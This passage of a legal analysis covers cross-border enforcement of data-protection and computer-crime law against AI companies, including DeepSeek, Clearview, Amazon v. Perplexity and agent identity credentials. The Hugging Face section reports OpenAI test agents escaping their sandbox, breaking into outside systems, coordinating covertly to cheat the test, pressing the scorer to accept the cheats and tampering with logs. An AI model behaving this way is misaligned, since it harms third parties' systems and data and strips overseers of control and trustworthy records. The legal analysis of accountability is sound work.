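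Money that a court awards to a private person is treated differently from a regulator's fine, even when the award is partly meant to force somebody to obey. In *De Fontbrune v. Wofsy* (2016), a federal appeals court considered a French award of €2 million against an American art publisher who had breached an order not to reproduce certain photographs. It held that California's recognition statute could cover the award because the money went to the copyright owner whose rights the publisher had infringed. So if Uber had no money in Amsterdam, the daily penalties it owed to two drivers might be easier to collect in California than a regulator's fine.

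The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019 commits member countries to enforcing one another's judgments in civil and commercial matters, but it expressly excludes administrative matters, such as a regulator's fine. It also excludes privacy, so it would not help Inês enforce an award of damages for a breach of the GDPR. The United States signed the convention in 2022, but a signature does not oblige American courts to enforce anything. Inês would still depend on the law of Ohio or California.

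Article 27 of the GDPR requires most companies covered by Article 3(2) to appoint a representative in the Union. This gives regulators a local contact, but not necessarily a way to collect money. In *Rondon v LexisNexis* (2021), the High Court in London held that people could not sue a representative for the foreign company's own breaches. A company that intends to ignore the regulation is also unlikely to appoint a representative.

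### DeepSeek's reply to Italy

DeepSeek's chatbot became popular around the world in January 2025. On 28 January Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, asked the two Chinese companies behind it for information. They replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, that they had removed the app from the Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to them.

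The Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) records that, a day later, the DeepSeek app was gone from Apple's and Google's stores, but the website still opened in Italy and registered users could log in. New users might have trouble registering, but the reason given on the site was "large-scale malicious attacks", not a decision to leave Italy.

The authority concluded that the companies were offering a service to people in Italy, so Article 3(2)(a) applied. It found that they had answered its questions inadequately, published a privacy policy only in English, stored data in China without the required safeguards and failed to appoint a representative. It ordered them to stop processing the data of people in Italy immediately and warned that failing to comply could lead to a criminal penalty as well as fines. It also opened a fuller investigation.

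The authority was probably right that Article 3(2) applied, but it gave little argument for this. Under the EDPB's guidelines, it is not enough that a website can be opened in Italy, and a privacy policy in English suggests, if anything, that the company did not have Italian users in mind. The app is better evidence because DeepSeek had offered it in the Italian app stores, and its removal from them showed that the company could treat Italy separately.

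The order's practical effect is harder to identify. The app had already disappeared when the authority issued it. The order bound the two companies but did not require internet providers to block the website, so Italians' access through a browser depended on companies that denied being subject to Italian law.

DeepSeek was more cooperative with other authorities. In June 2025 Italy's competition authority opened a case about whether the company warned users clearly enough that its answers could be false, and it closed the case the following winter after DeepSeek made binding commitments to improve the warnings. After South Korea's privacy regulator raised concerns, DeepSeek suspended downloads there in February 2025, appointed a local agent and returned to the app stores in April. Both authorities asked for changes that DeepSeek could make while keeping its users, whereas the Garante ordered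 it to stop handling Italians' data altogether, which left much less to negotiate.

### Berlin's notice to the app stores

Berlin's data-protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, tried to enforce the law against DeepSeek through Apple and Google. In May 2025 she asked the company to stop unlawfully sending German users' data to China or to withdraw its apps from the German app stores. DeepSeek did neither, so on 27 June she reported the apps to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

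Kamp had a firmer basis for applying the GDPR than the Garante had set out. The app had a German description in the app stores and could be used in German, and both are on the EDPB's list of signs of targeting. She objected that DeepSeek had not shown that the data would be as well protected in China as in the EU.

A notice under Article 16 is weaker than an order. Apple and Google had to examine it promptly and fairly, but they could decide for themselves whether to act. A platform that knows about illegal content and leaves it up can lose its protection from liability, so it has some reason to act. However, a notice establishes such knowledge only if a careful company could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A company can easily do this for a counterfeit handbag, but judging whether Chinese law protects personal data well enough takes detailed legal analysis.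 Neither company appears to have announced a removal in the months that followed.

Even a removal would not have affected the website, but it would have made the service much less convenient. It would have required cooperation from only two companies, both with large businesses in Europe.

### Copies of an open-weight model

None of these measures affects copies of the model. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model, which are the numbers it learned in training and that anyone needs to run it. The licence let people copy, change and sell the model. On 29 January, the day the companies replied to the Garante, Microsoft added R1 to its cloud service. The full model needs several specialised chips, but DeepSeek also released smaller versions that run on a laptop.

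When someone in Milan uses DeepSeek's website, the conversation goes to the company in China. The Garante's order covers this use because it concerns data that the two companies process as part of their service. It does not cover a firm in Milan that runs a downloaded copy of the model on its own machine, since DeepSeek receives nothing from that firm and could not recall the copy.

Running a local copy is only a limited loophole. The Garante and Kamp both objected to data going to China, and a local copy does not send it there. The Milan firm is also established in the EU and becomes the controller of any personal data it enters, so Article 3(1) covers it. If a Lisbon employer used a copy of R1 to rank applicants, the Portuguese authority could investigate that employer without contacting DeepSeek.

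Enforcement is difficult when the objection is to the model itself, for example that DeepSeek trained it unlawfully on personal data. In December 2024 the EDPB advised that a company deploying another developer's model should check, to an appropriate extent, whether that developer had broken the law. But few businesses could find out how DeepSeek trained R1, and a regulator would have to pursue the businesses using it one by one. The regulator could act against a copy on a server in Ohio no more easily than against any other foreign system.

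### Other ways to put pressure on a company

Which enforcement measures work against a company abroad depends on what it still wants from the country. DeepSeek wants users, while Clearview can do without European customers and needs only photographs, many of which it can copy from websites in the United States.

| Route | Who has to cooperate | Clearview | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | The company, or a court where it has money | Ignored in the EU, under appeal in the UK | Threatened in Italy for disobeying the order |
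| App store | Apple and Google | Little use, since agencies buy from it directly | Notice in Germany |
| Network blocking | Internet providers | Would not stop it copying photographs elsewhere | Would affect the website, but not copies of the model |
| Local customers | Businesses and public bodies in the country | Ban on use in the Netherlands | Possible for businesses that use the hosted service |
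| Criminal complaint | Prosecutors | Filed in Austria | Possible in Italy if the companies disobey |

Internet providers usually block a website by no longer translating its name into the numerical address that a browser needs. Users can get round this by choosing another translation service or by connecting through a virtual private network, which makes them appear to be in another country. Blocking can still pressure a company to comply. In August 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court had the social network X, which had about 20 million users in Brazil, blocked for disobeying its orders. X returned in October after paying its fines and naming a legal representative. The block was not the only pressure on X, because the court had also taken money from the Brazilian accounts of X and Starlink, a related company, and few AI companies abroad would have as much within a court's reach.

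Regulators have had clearer success against local customers. In 2021 Sweden's authority fined the country's police 2.5 million kronor because officers had used Clearview. The Dutch authority has banned the use of Clearview in the Netherlands and warned businesses that work with it to expect "hefty fines", as Fortune (2024) reported. The authority can reach a Dutch business's assets. The ban keeps the service out of the country, but police elsewhere can still search the faces of Dutch people in Clearview's database.

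A criminal complaint is aimed at individuals. On 28 October 2025 noyb asked Austrian prosecutors to act against Clearview and its managers. According to The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025), noyb hoped to succeed where administrative penalties had struggled. Austrian law makes it an offence to use unlawfully obtained personal data for profit or to cause harm, punishable by up to a year in prison. The managers could be arrested if they travelled to Europe, a risk that affects them more personally than a fine on the company. But prosecutors would first have to take up the case, and Clearview would no doubt argue that it copied only photographs that people had made public.

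Most of these measures would not help Inês even if the GDPR covered her rejection. The Ohio employer has no app to remove and no Portuguese customers to warn, and an American court would not collect a fine for the Portuguese authority. The authority could try to have the careers page blocked in Portugal, but that would mainly stop people there from applying for the job.

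## Amazon, Hugging Face and the acts of AI agents

The screening software that rejected Inês worked only on applications sent by the employer's careers page. An AI agent can also act on other companies' computers, for example by logging in to an online shop and buying something. A court has to decide whose act this was before it can say where it happened. Two American disputes from 2026 raise that question. In one, shoppers told an agent what to do on Amazon's website, and in the other, OpenAI's agents attacked a company without being told to.

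### A shopping assistant in the browser

Perplexity, an AI company in San Francisco, makes a web browser called Comet. It runs on the user's own computer like any other browser, but it has an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop on the user's behalf. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes what happens when somebody asks the Assistant to find an item on Amazon:

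1. The user's browser requests a page from Amazon's server and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions on how to navigate the page.
4. The Assistant carries out the instructions in the browser, which contacts Amazon again if necessary.

Perplexity's servers guide the shopping but never exchange messages with Amazon's.

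Before Comet was released, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not authorised to use the store. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to use a "user-agent string" (text that identifies a browser to a website) that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. Amazon then tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter. When neither worked, it sued in November 2025.

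Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and on a similar California statute. Under the CFAA, a company can sue anyone who intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation, obtains information from it and causes a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal trial court in San Francisco, granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, although she thought the question was close. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that, in her view, an agent may break the law by entering an account against the website operator's wishes, even if the account holder has agreed. A shopper who shared her password with Perplexity therefore could not give it permission on Amazon's behalf.

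### Why the court held that the user accessed Amazon

Perplexity appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California. At the hearing in June, one judge suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then entered Amazon's computers. Another said that the CFAA, enacted in 1986, was "not really built" to consider AI, and asked whether an AI agent ever has intent (Stockopedia).

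On 4 August the court vacated the injunction because Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had accessed its computers at all, so the court did not have to answer the question about intent. The judges took "access" to mean entering a computer system or a particular part of one, as the U.S. Supreme Court had in an earlier case (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*).

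They first asked whether Perplexity communicated directly with Amazon's servers, and found that it did not. They drew the technical details from *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation, Alliance for Responsible Data Collection* (2026), which the digital rights group EFF and four other organisations filed in support of Perplexity.

The court then held that the user, rather than Perplexity, enters Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person, and the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Because the CFAA is also a criminal statute, the court resolved doubts about its meaning against liability. It worried that Amazon's reading could make shoppers criminals for helping Perplexity access its computers.

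The point about persons explains why the Assistant itself cannot access a computer in the legal sense. It does not explain why the Assistant is the shopper's tool rather than Perplexity's, even though Perplexity's servers work out how to navigate the page. The court seems to have treated it as the shopper's tool because the shopper gives the order and the shopper's computer contacts Amazon. The shopper's order is the better reason, and it also fits the BlackBerry and casino cases, in which the judges treated the customer as the user.

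The second fact separated Perplexity from the defendant in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, Amazon's main precedent. Power Ventures ran a site that combined people's social media accounts, and the Ninth Circuit had held it liable under the CFAA for continuing to access Facebook after the company objected. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, the difference was that Power Ventures' own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook's platform without passing through a user's machine.

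This makes the outcome depend on how a company arranges its equipment. Suppose Perplexity moved the browser to its own servers and showed the shopper only a picture of it. The shopper would give the same order and receive the same parcel, but Perplexity's computers would now contact Amazon's, and Perplexity might be liable. WSGR Data Advisor advises makers of agents to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites their tools visit. The patent courts, by contrast, had tried to stop companies from avoiding liability by moving a machine.

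### What the court left open

The judges were ruling on a preliminary injunction, so they assessed only who was likely to win on the evidence so far. They said they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort. The result under the CFAA might also be different for an agent that was more independent or in direct contact with a website.

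The court also noted that Amazon can still regulate access through the terms of service its users accept. Commenting on McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where this leaves the users, whom Amazon might now sue. He also recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster won against a company that supplied ticket-buying software, even though, as he understands the facts, ticket brokers ran the software. Perplexity could similarly lose on another legal theory.

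Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the decision had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents" (MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case has gone back to the trial court.

### A shopper in Lisbon

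*Amazon v. Perplexity* decides who acts when a user relies on an AI agent. The choice between countries' laws didn't arise because both companies are American and Amazon sued under American statutes. If the user were abroad, who acts would affect which country's law applies.

Suppose Inês uses Comet in Lisbon to shop on Amazon.com, against Amazon's terms. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, she is the person who accesses Amazon's computers. To use the CFAA against her, Amazon would need an American court with jurisdiction over her and a Portuguese court willing to enforce the judgment.

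European consumer law would apply to a claim for breach of the terms of service. If Amazon directs its business to Portugal, Brussels I Recast lets it sue a consumer there only in the Portuguese courts. Rome I lets the parties choose American law, but that choice cannot deprive Inês of mandatory consumer protection under Portuguese law. The same rules would apply if Amazon sued customers like her in other member states.

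If the court had decided that Perplexity accessed the computers, Amazon would have had one defendant in San Francisco, however many users there were and wherever they lived. The Workday plaintiffs achieved something similar by arguing that the vendor, acting from California, took part in every rejection. The two rulings don't conflict, because liability under California's discrimination law depends on who took part in an employment decision, while liability under the CFAA depends on who accessed a computer.

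Data-protection law may also apply, because Perplexity receives the Assistant's screenshots, which may show Inês's name, address and past orders. If Perplexity offers Comet to people in the EU, Article 3(2) of the GDPR covers its handling of that data, even though the flow of screenshots did not amount to "access" under the CFAA.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of experimental models in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. Agents running on those models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face reported that the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

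METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. Between 7 and 13 July about 1,200 agents, each supposedly confined to its own test environment, communicated through a channel that OpenAI had not approved. Within four hours they had a general method of cheating on the test. They then spent several days trying to make the scoring system accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

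Hugging Face believed the intrusion was an attempt to get the answers to the test, while METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. On either account, the agents were pursuing a task from OpenAI by means OpenAI had not asked for.

| | Perplexity's Assistant | OpenAI's test agents |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the task | The shopper | OpenAI |
| Who chose the outside computer | The shopper | No person, as far as is known |
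| Whether a user's browser made the contact | Yes | No |
| Whether the owner had consented | Amazon had refused | Hugging Face had not been asked |

The Ninth Circuit's reasoning is hard to apply to the Hugging Face incident because there was no shopper to whom a court could attribute the access. If an agent is a tool that cannot legally be the one accessing a computer, then either OpenAI accessed Hugging Face's computers or nobody did. OpenAI would have a weaker defence than Perplexity on this point, because its agents did not work through a customer's browser. Its better defence is that no one at the company intended the access.

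### Where a computer crime happens

A computer's location matters more in criminal law than it did in the patent cases, because the computer is what the law protects. In *United States v. Ivanov* (2001), a hacker in Russia who had broken into a Connecticut company's computers argued that American law did not apply to what he had done in Russia. A federal court held that both the access and its harmful effects had occurred in Connecticut, where the computers were. The United States could enforce its law against him because the FBI had lured him to Seattle with a fake job interview.

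Since 2001, the CFAA's definition of a "protected computer" has expressly included computers outside the United States whose use affects American commerce or communication. An American prosecutor could therefore rely on the computer's location if it was in the United States, or on the effects there if it was abroad.

The main treaty on the subject is the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which the United States and Portugal have joined. Article 22 requires each member country to have jurisdiction over offences committed in its territory. The convention's explanatory report says that this includes an attack from abroad on a computer in the country. Unless it opts out, a country must also have jurisdiction over offences its nationals commit abroad, if the conduct is a crime where they commit it.

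Several countries can therefore claim jurisdiction over the same attack. Article 22 requires them to consult "where appropriate" about which should prosecute, but does not rank their claims. OpenAI is based in San Francisco, while Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York and an office in Paris. If the agents entered only computers in the United States, American law would be the obvious choice. If they also entered one in France, French prosecutors could claim jurisdiction without showing that anyone at OpenAI had been there.

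### The problem of criminal intent

Even when a court has jurisdiction over the place, a conviction for one of the CFAA's main offences requires proof that a person accessed a computer intentionally or knowingly. The Budapest Convention likewise defines illegal access as an intentional act.

The case is legally simple when a user tells an agent to break into a computer. American law punishes a person who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if they did it themselves, so the agent's state of mind is irrelevant. At Hugging Face, however, the agents chose the target, and the prosecution would have to prove that a person had the necessary intent.

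A company can be criminally liable in the United States for a crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit, but an employee still has to commit the crime. Under the Budapest Convention, a company must also be liable if its managers' lack of supervision or control made an offence possible. This rule applies only if a "natural person" under the company's authority, not software, committed the offence.

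Evidence of what staff knew could therefore be decisive. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped before the attack. Missing the signs would be careless, but it would not mean that staff intended the access. A prosecutor would have a much better case if someone understood that agents were entering other companies' computers and let them continue.

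The gap resembles the one that troubled Judge Lin in the Workday case, where an employer might not know that its vendor's software discriminated. There are good reasons not to close the gap by weakening the intent requirement. Criminal penalties for careless testing could also fall on researchers who make honest mistakes, and civil law can deal with carelessness.

### California's civil suit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a civil suit against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court, alleging that they had created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law. Neither claim requires proof that OpenAI intended to break into Hugging Face.

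The territorial basis is OpenAI's conduct in California. The California Attorney General describes the Unfair Competition Law as applying to "businesses in California", and blames OpenAI for choosing to test dangerous models in a flawed environment and for making misleading statements about safety. On this theory, the attack resulted from earlier decisions by people at OpenAI, so the agents' legal status hardly matters. The EU's Court of Justice reasoned similarly in *Wintersteiger* when it located an automatic advertisement where the advertiser decided to start the process.

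The theory also helps California distinguish *Sullivan v. Oracle*, the overtime case under the same statute, where the policy that Oracle adopted in California was not itself the unlawful act. Bonta can argue that the unsafe testing and the deception are themselves unlawful. OpenAI could reply that the harm to Hugging Face occurred in New York or wherever the computers were. That reply is weaker against the nuisance claim, which concerns a continuing danger to the public, including Californians.

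Bonta says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, he also alleges that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports an OpenAI spokesperson's response that the suit seemed to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. He added that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet tested either account.

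The state seeks $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents once against each defendant, the total would be $400,000, but the court could reach a far larger sum by counting misleading statements to the public separately. The orders Bonta wants, which would make OpenAI change how it tests its models and surrender profits, matter more than the penalties. OpenAI has its headquarters in the city where the court sits, so California would not have the difficulty that European regulators had with Clearview.

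Other states are less directly connected to the testing. In August, 15 state attorneys general led by Iowa's told OpenAI to preserve evidence and said that it might have broken state and federal law, including consumer-protection law (MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026)). Iowa could not easily argue that the testing happened there. For a consumer-protection claim, its strongest connection would be residents who used OpenAI's products and relied on the company's statements about safety.

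### The European Commission and the research exemption

The European Commission can regulate OpenAI without showing that any computer in Europe was attacked. The AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is established. If a model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, Article 55 requires its provider to assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

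The Next Web reported that by mid-October 2026 the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. Anthropic had disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems during tests. Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

The companies may answer that the Act does not cover the tests. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on AI systems or models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. The exclusion does not extend to "testing in real world conditions".

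The exemption arguably applies under the Act's wording, because the agents ran on experimental models that OpenAI was testing. The exception for real-world testing seems not to apply, because the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and OpenAI did not intend to try anything out on Hugging Face. A practical argument for the exemption is that companies should look for dangerous abilities before they release a model, and may look less hard if a failed test brings them under the Act.

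On the other hand, Article 55 expressly refers to systemic risks that may stem from the "development" of a model. That word would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. It would also be odd if a company that openly planned a real-world trial lost the exemption, while one that failed to keep a test inside the laboratory kept it.

Whether the exemption applies may depend on how the experimental models relate to OpenAI's existing products. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission treats a model's life as starting with its main training run and including later development by the same provider. If the agents used new versions of a model already on sale in the EU, the Commission can argue that the period "prior to" release had ended. If they used a new model that OpenAI had trained but never released, the case for the exemption looks considerably stronger.

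Timing could also limit any penalty. The Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack. The duties had applied to new models for a year by then, but OpenAI could object to a fine for what happened in July. Even if OpenAI showed that its testing was exempt from the AI Act, Article 2(8) would still require the testing to comply with other applicable EU law.

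### Whether an AI agent is a legal agent

American lawyers mostly resist applying the law of agency to AI agents, even though the name suggests it. Under that law, a principal is legally responsible for many of the acts of somebody who works on its behalf. The American Law Institute's third restatement of agency (2006), drafted by Deborah DeMott, a law professor at Duke University, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it.

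The reasoning is that both principal and agent must be persons, able to hold rights and owe duties. A legal agent agrees to act for the principal and under its control, owes it loyalty, and can be sued for its own wrongs. None of this applies to software. If a program malfunctions in a way nobody expected, its user faces the same legal consequences as with any other faulty instrument. Accordingly, the alleged agent in the Workday case was the vendor, a company, and not its software.

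If the law treats an AI agent as an instrument, its user can still be liable for what it does. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia heard a case about a chatbot that had given an Air Canada passenger wrong information about a discount. The airline in effect suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was simply part of the airline's website, and it ordered the airline to pay.

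Samir Chopra and Laurence White argue in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011) that agency law is better suited than the idea of an instrument to software that makes choices its operator did not foresee, because agency law already has rules on how far a principal is bound. If a buying agent had authority to spend €500 but agreed to pay €50,000, a court could ask what authority the seller reasonably believed it had. There is no obvious answer to that question if the agent is treated as an instrument.

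In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose judging what AI programs do by objective standards, such as reasonable care, and holding the people and companies behind them responsible. This approach does not require software to have intentions. Courts could borrow the rule of responsibility from the law on principals without deciding that a program can agree to anything or owe anybody loyalty.

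The instrument view is sufficient for Perplexity's Assistant, although it leaves open whose instrument the Assistant is. It works less well for the attack on Hugging Face, because no one at OpenAI appears to have used the agents for that purpose. Under agency law, a court would at least ask whether the agents were doing OpenAI's work at the time, and they arguably were. But California's suit makes a simpler claim. It alleges that OpenAI itself was careless in testing, which a court can decide without settling what an AI agent is.

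Whether the law treats an AI agent as a legal agent or as a tool may make less difference to jurisdiction than expected. New York's courts can hear certain claims against people elsewhere who transact business in the state "in person or through an agent". If a company in Lisbon used an AI agent to negotiate a purchase from a New York supplier, it could object that software is not an agent under that rule, but the supplier would answer that the company had then negotiated the purchase itself, using a computer. In 2006 New York's highest court accepted jurisdiction over a Montana public body that had negotiated a bond sale by electronic messages without sending anybody to New York.

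## Proposals to identify agents and the people behind them

A court can treat an AI agent as somebody's tool only if it can find out whose it is. This was easy in the two disputes from 2026, because Amazon knew who made the Assistant and OpenAI acknowledged its test agents. But an agent that opens an account at an online shop, pays with a stolen card and disappears may leave only an internet address, which may belong to a company that rents servers to thousands of customers.

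### What a court needs to know

To act on a complaint about an unknown agent, a court or regulator needs four facts:

- Which system acted, and which instance of it. An instance is one running copy with its own task, and a popular product may have thousands of them at the same moment.
- For whom the agent acted.
- What authority that person or company had given it.
- Where somebody can serve papers on that person or company.

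A defendant's address matters because the Hague Service Convention, the main treaty on delivering court papers abroad, does not apply when that address is unknown.

Courts already have ways to get some of these facts. In the United States, a claimant can sue an unknown defendant as "John Doe" and ask the court to order other companies to hand over their records. If the shop's logs lead to a server company in Virginia, that company may know which customer was renting the machine. The customer may be an agent company, which may know its user. Each step takes time, and the search fails if a company kept no records or is in a country whose courts will not help. Even complete records may not show what the user authorised.

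An agent credential is meant to supply these facts from the start. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) explain in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly authorized it. For example, a password that opens an account does not prove that the account holder agreed to a particular purchase.

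### Identifiers for running agents

The idea of giving each running agent its own identifier comes largely from *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan, Noam Kolt and colleagues. They compare it with aviation, where a record may concern one particular Boeing 747 or every aircraft of that type. Their identifier belongs to an instance, such as a single chat session. It would work roughly like this:

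1. The company that deploys the system gives each instance an identifier.
2. The company links the identifier to information about the system, such as its safety certificates, and about that instance.
3. A person or website dealing with the instance looks up the information and decides whether to continue.
4. If something goes wrong, an investigator uses the identifier to find out whom to question, or whom to ask to shut the instance down.

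Chan and his colleagues think identifiers are most justified for AI systems that can have a large effect, for example by making payments or contacting people. That limit is sensible because few people need to trace an agent that summarises a newspaper.

An identifier alone is easy to fake, just as a car's number plate is easy to copy. It also reveals more about the system than about what the user wanted. A shop may know that session 4,127 of a shopping agent bought a camera without knowing whether anybody had asked for one.

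### Signed permission from the user

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and colleagues, adds the user's permission. The design extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people log in to one website with an account from another. It uses three digital records, or tokens:

- An identity token comes from a service that has checked who the user is.
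- An agent token describes the agent, much as Chan's identifier does.
- A delegation token refers to the other two and states what the user allows this agent to do, and until when.

Digital signatures protect the tokens. The signer creates a signature with a private key, a secret number, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If somebody changed the spending limit from €600 to €6,000 after the user signed, the check would fail.

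South and his colleagues also want to turn instructions in ordinary language into rules that software can enforce. This works well for "spend no more than €600 at this shop" but badly for "find my mother something nice". Even if a court could verify the signature on the second instruction, it would still have to decide what the user had authorised.

### Work at NIST and the internet standards bodies

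Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) report in *Who Governs the Machine?* that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a project in 2026 on the identity and authorisation of software and AI agents. The project is at NIST's cybersecurity centre, which shows businesses how to apply existing standards. The centre's concept paper of February 2026 concentrated on agents inside businesses, where an employer can find out who is responsible from its own accounts. It is harder to find out who is responsible for an unknown agent from another country.

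The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on automated visitors to websites. In the approach it is developing, a company publishes a public key and its agents sign each request with the matching private key, so the website can verify which company sent the agent. OpenAI has signed its ChatGPT agent's requests in a similar way since 2025. The signature identifies OpenAI but not the user who gave the agent its task.

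The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) has a standard format for credentials that a website can verify without contacting the issuer each time. Under Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google published in April 2025, each agent publishes an "agent card" listing its abilities and how to authenticate to it. According to Kurtz and Krawiecka, agents pass instructions and credentials down chains, but software rarely verifies the relationships within a chain, and people rarely decide who is accountable.

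An IETF standard from 2020 lets a token list everyone in a chain of delegation, but the recipient must decide on access using only the token's main contents and the current actor. Earlier actors are listed only for information. This keeps the decision simple for a computer, but a court tracing an unauthorised purchase would probably care most about the first person in the chain.

### A credential for Inês's shopping agent

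Suppose Inês, in Lisbon, asks an agent to buy a camera from a shop in New York for up to €600. A company in California supplies the agent and runs it on servers in Virginia. Her credential could combine Chan's and South's designs, and add an address for service and a declared jurisdiction. No current standard requires all of these fields.

| Field | Entry | Who signs it |
|---|---|---|
| System | Product name and version, name of the agent company | Agent company |
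| Instance | Number of this run, its start time and its public key | Agent company |
| Server | Virginia | Agent company |
| Principal | A reference number that stands for Inês | Portuguese identity service |
| Address for service | A contact in Lisbon that forwards court papers to her | Portuguese identity service |
| Authority | Buy one camera from this shop for at most €600 | Inês |
| Sub-agents | Allowed, with no wider authority | Inês |
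| Expiry | Two hours after the start | Inês |
| Declared jurisdiction | Portugal | Inês |

EU member states must offer digital identity wallets by the end of 2026, and Inês might use hers to prove who she is and sign the delegation. But the wallets are for people and businesses, and have no standard way to link a person to an agent.

When the agent reaches the checkout, the shop's software would do the following:

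1. It checks the signatures and whether it trusts the identity service and the agent company.
2. It confirms that the credential has not expired and that nobody has revoked it.
3. It sends the agent a fresh random number to sign with the key for this run. A thief who had copied the credential without the private key could not do this.
4. It compares the order with Inês's permission and refuses a second camera or a price of €700.
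5. It stores the credential and the signed order.

In a dispute, a court can use the stored record to identify which run placed the order and how much authority Inês had given it. Showing the seller this limit would answer the question that Samir Chopra and Laurence White raise about a buying agent that overspends, because a seller who could see the €600 limit could not reasonably believe that the agent was allowed to spend more.

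The shop cannot learn Inês's name from the record. A New York court could request it from the Portuguese identity service through the Hague Evidence Convention, a treaty on obtaining evidence abroad to which both countries belong. Seeking the customer's details from the agent company in California would probably be quicker. The server field can also help locate the logs, although it should not determine which law applies.

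A signature also cannot prove that the agent company described its product truthfully or that Inês read the permission before signing. Even if the credential shows that everything happened as she wished, the dispute might be about whether the camera worked.

### Agents that copy, split and merge

The credential depends on an agent remaining one agent. *How to Count AIs* (2026), by Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, explains why the law may not be able to rely on this. AI agents have no bodies, and they can copy themselves, split, merge, work in swarms and vanish. A seemingly single agent may already be a group of instances running on several models.

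Suppose Inês's agent makes three copies of itself to negotiate with three shops, and one copy lies about a competitor's price. The copies then combine their notes into one agent and delete themselves. The copy that lied no longer exists, but the remaining agent has its memories and those of the two copies that behaved well.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib separate two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification ties an AI's action to a human principal. In the example, that principal is Inês, however many copies there were. "Thick" identification distinguishes individual AIs as lasting units with stable goals. Using the law to change an agent's own behaviour, for instance by penalising the one that lied, would require thick identification.

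Limited identification is enough for most present claims. For example, California can sue OpenAI without finding out which agent first entered Hugging Face's systems. Identification is more complicated when agents with different owners merge. If Inês's agent merged with a Madrid buyer's agent to negotiate a discount for both, any dishonest statement by the combined agent would be made on behalf of two principals in two countries.

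The paper proposes a new legal entity, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. The owner would provide the thin identification, and incentives would produce the thick kind. If a reckless AI could cost the A-corp its money, the AIs in charge would have reason to share control only with AIs that had the same goals. Courts could then count A-corps instead of deciding whether two copies of an AI were the same agent.

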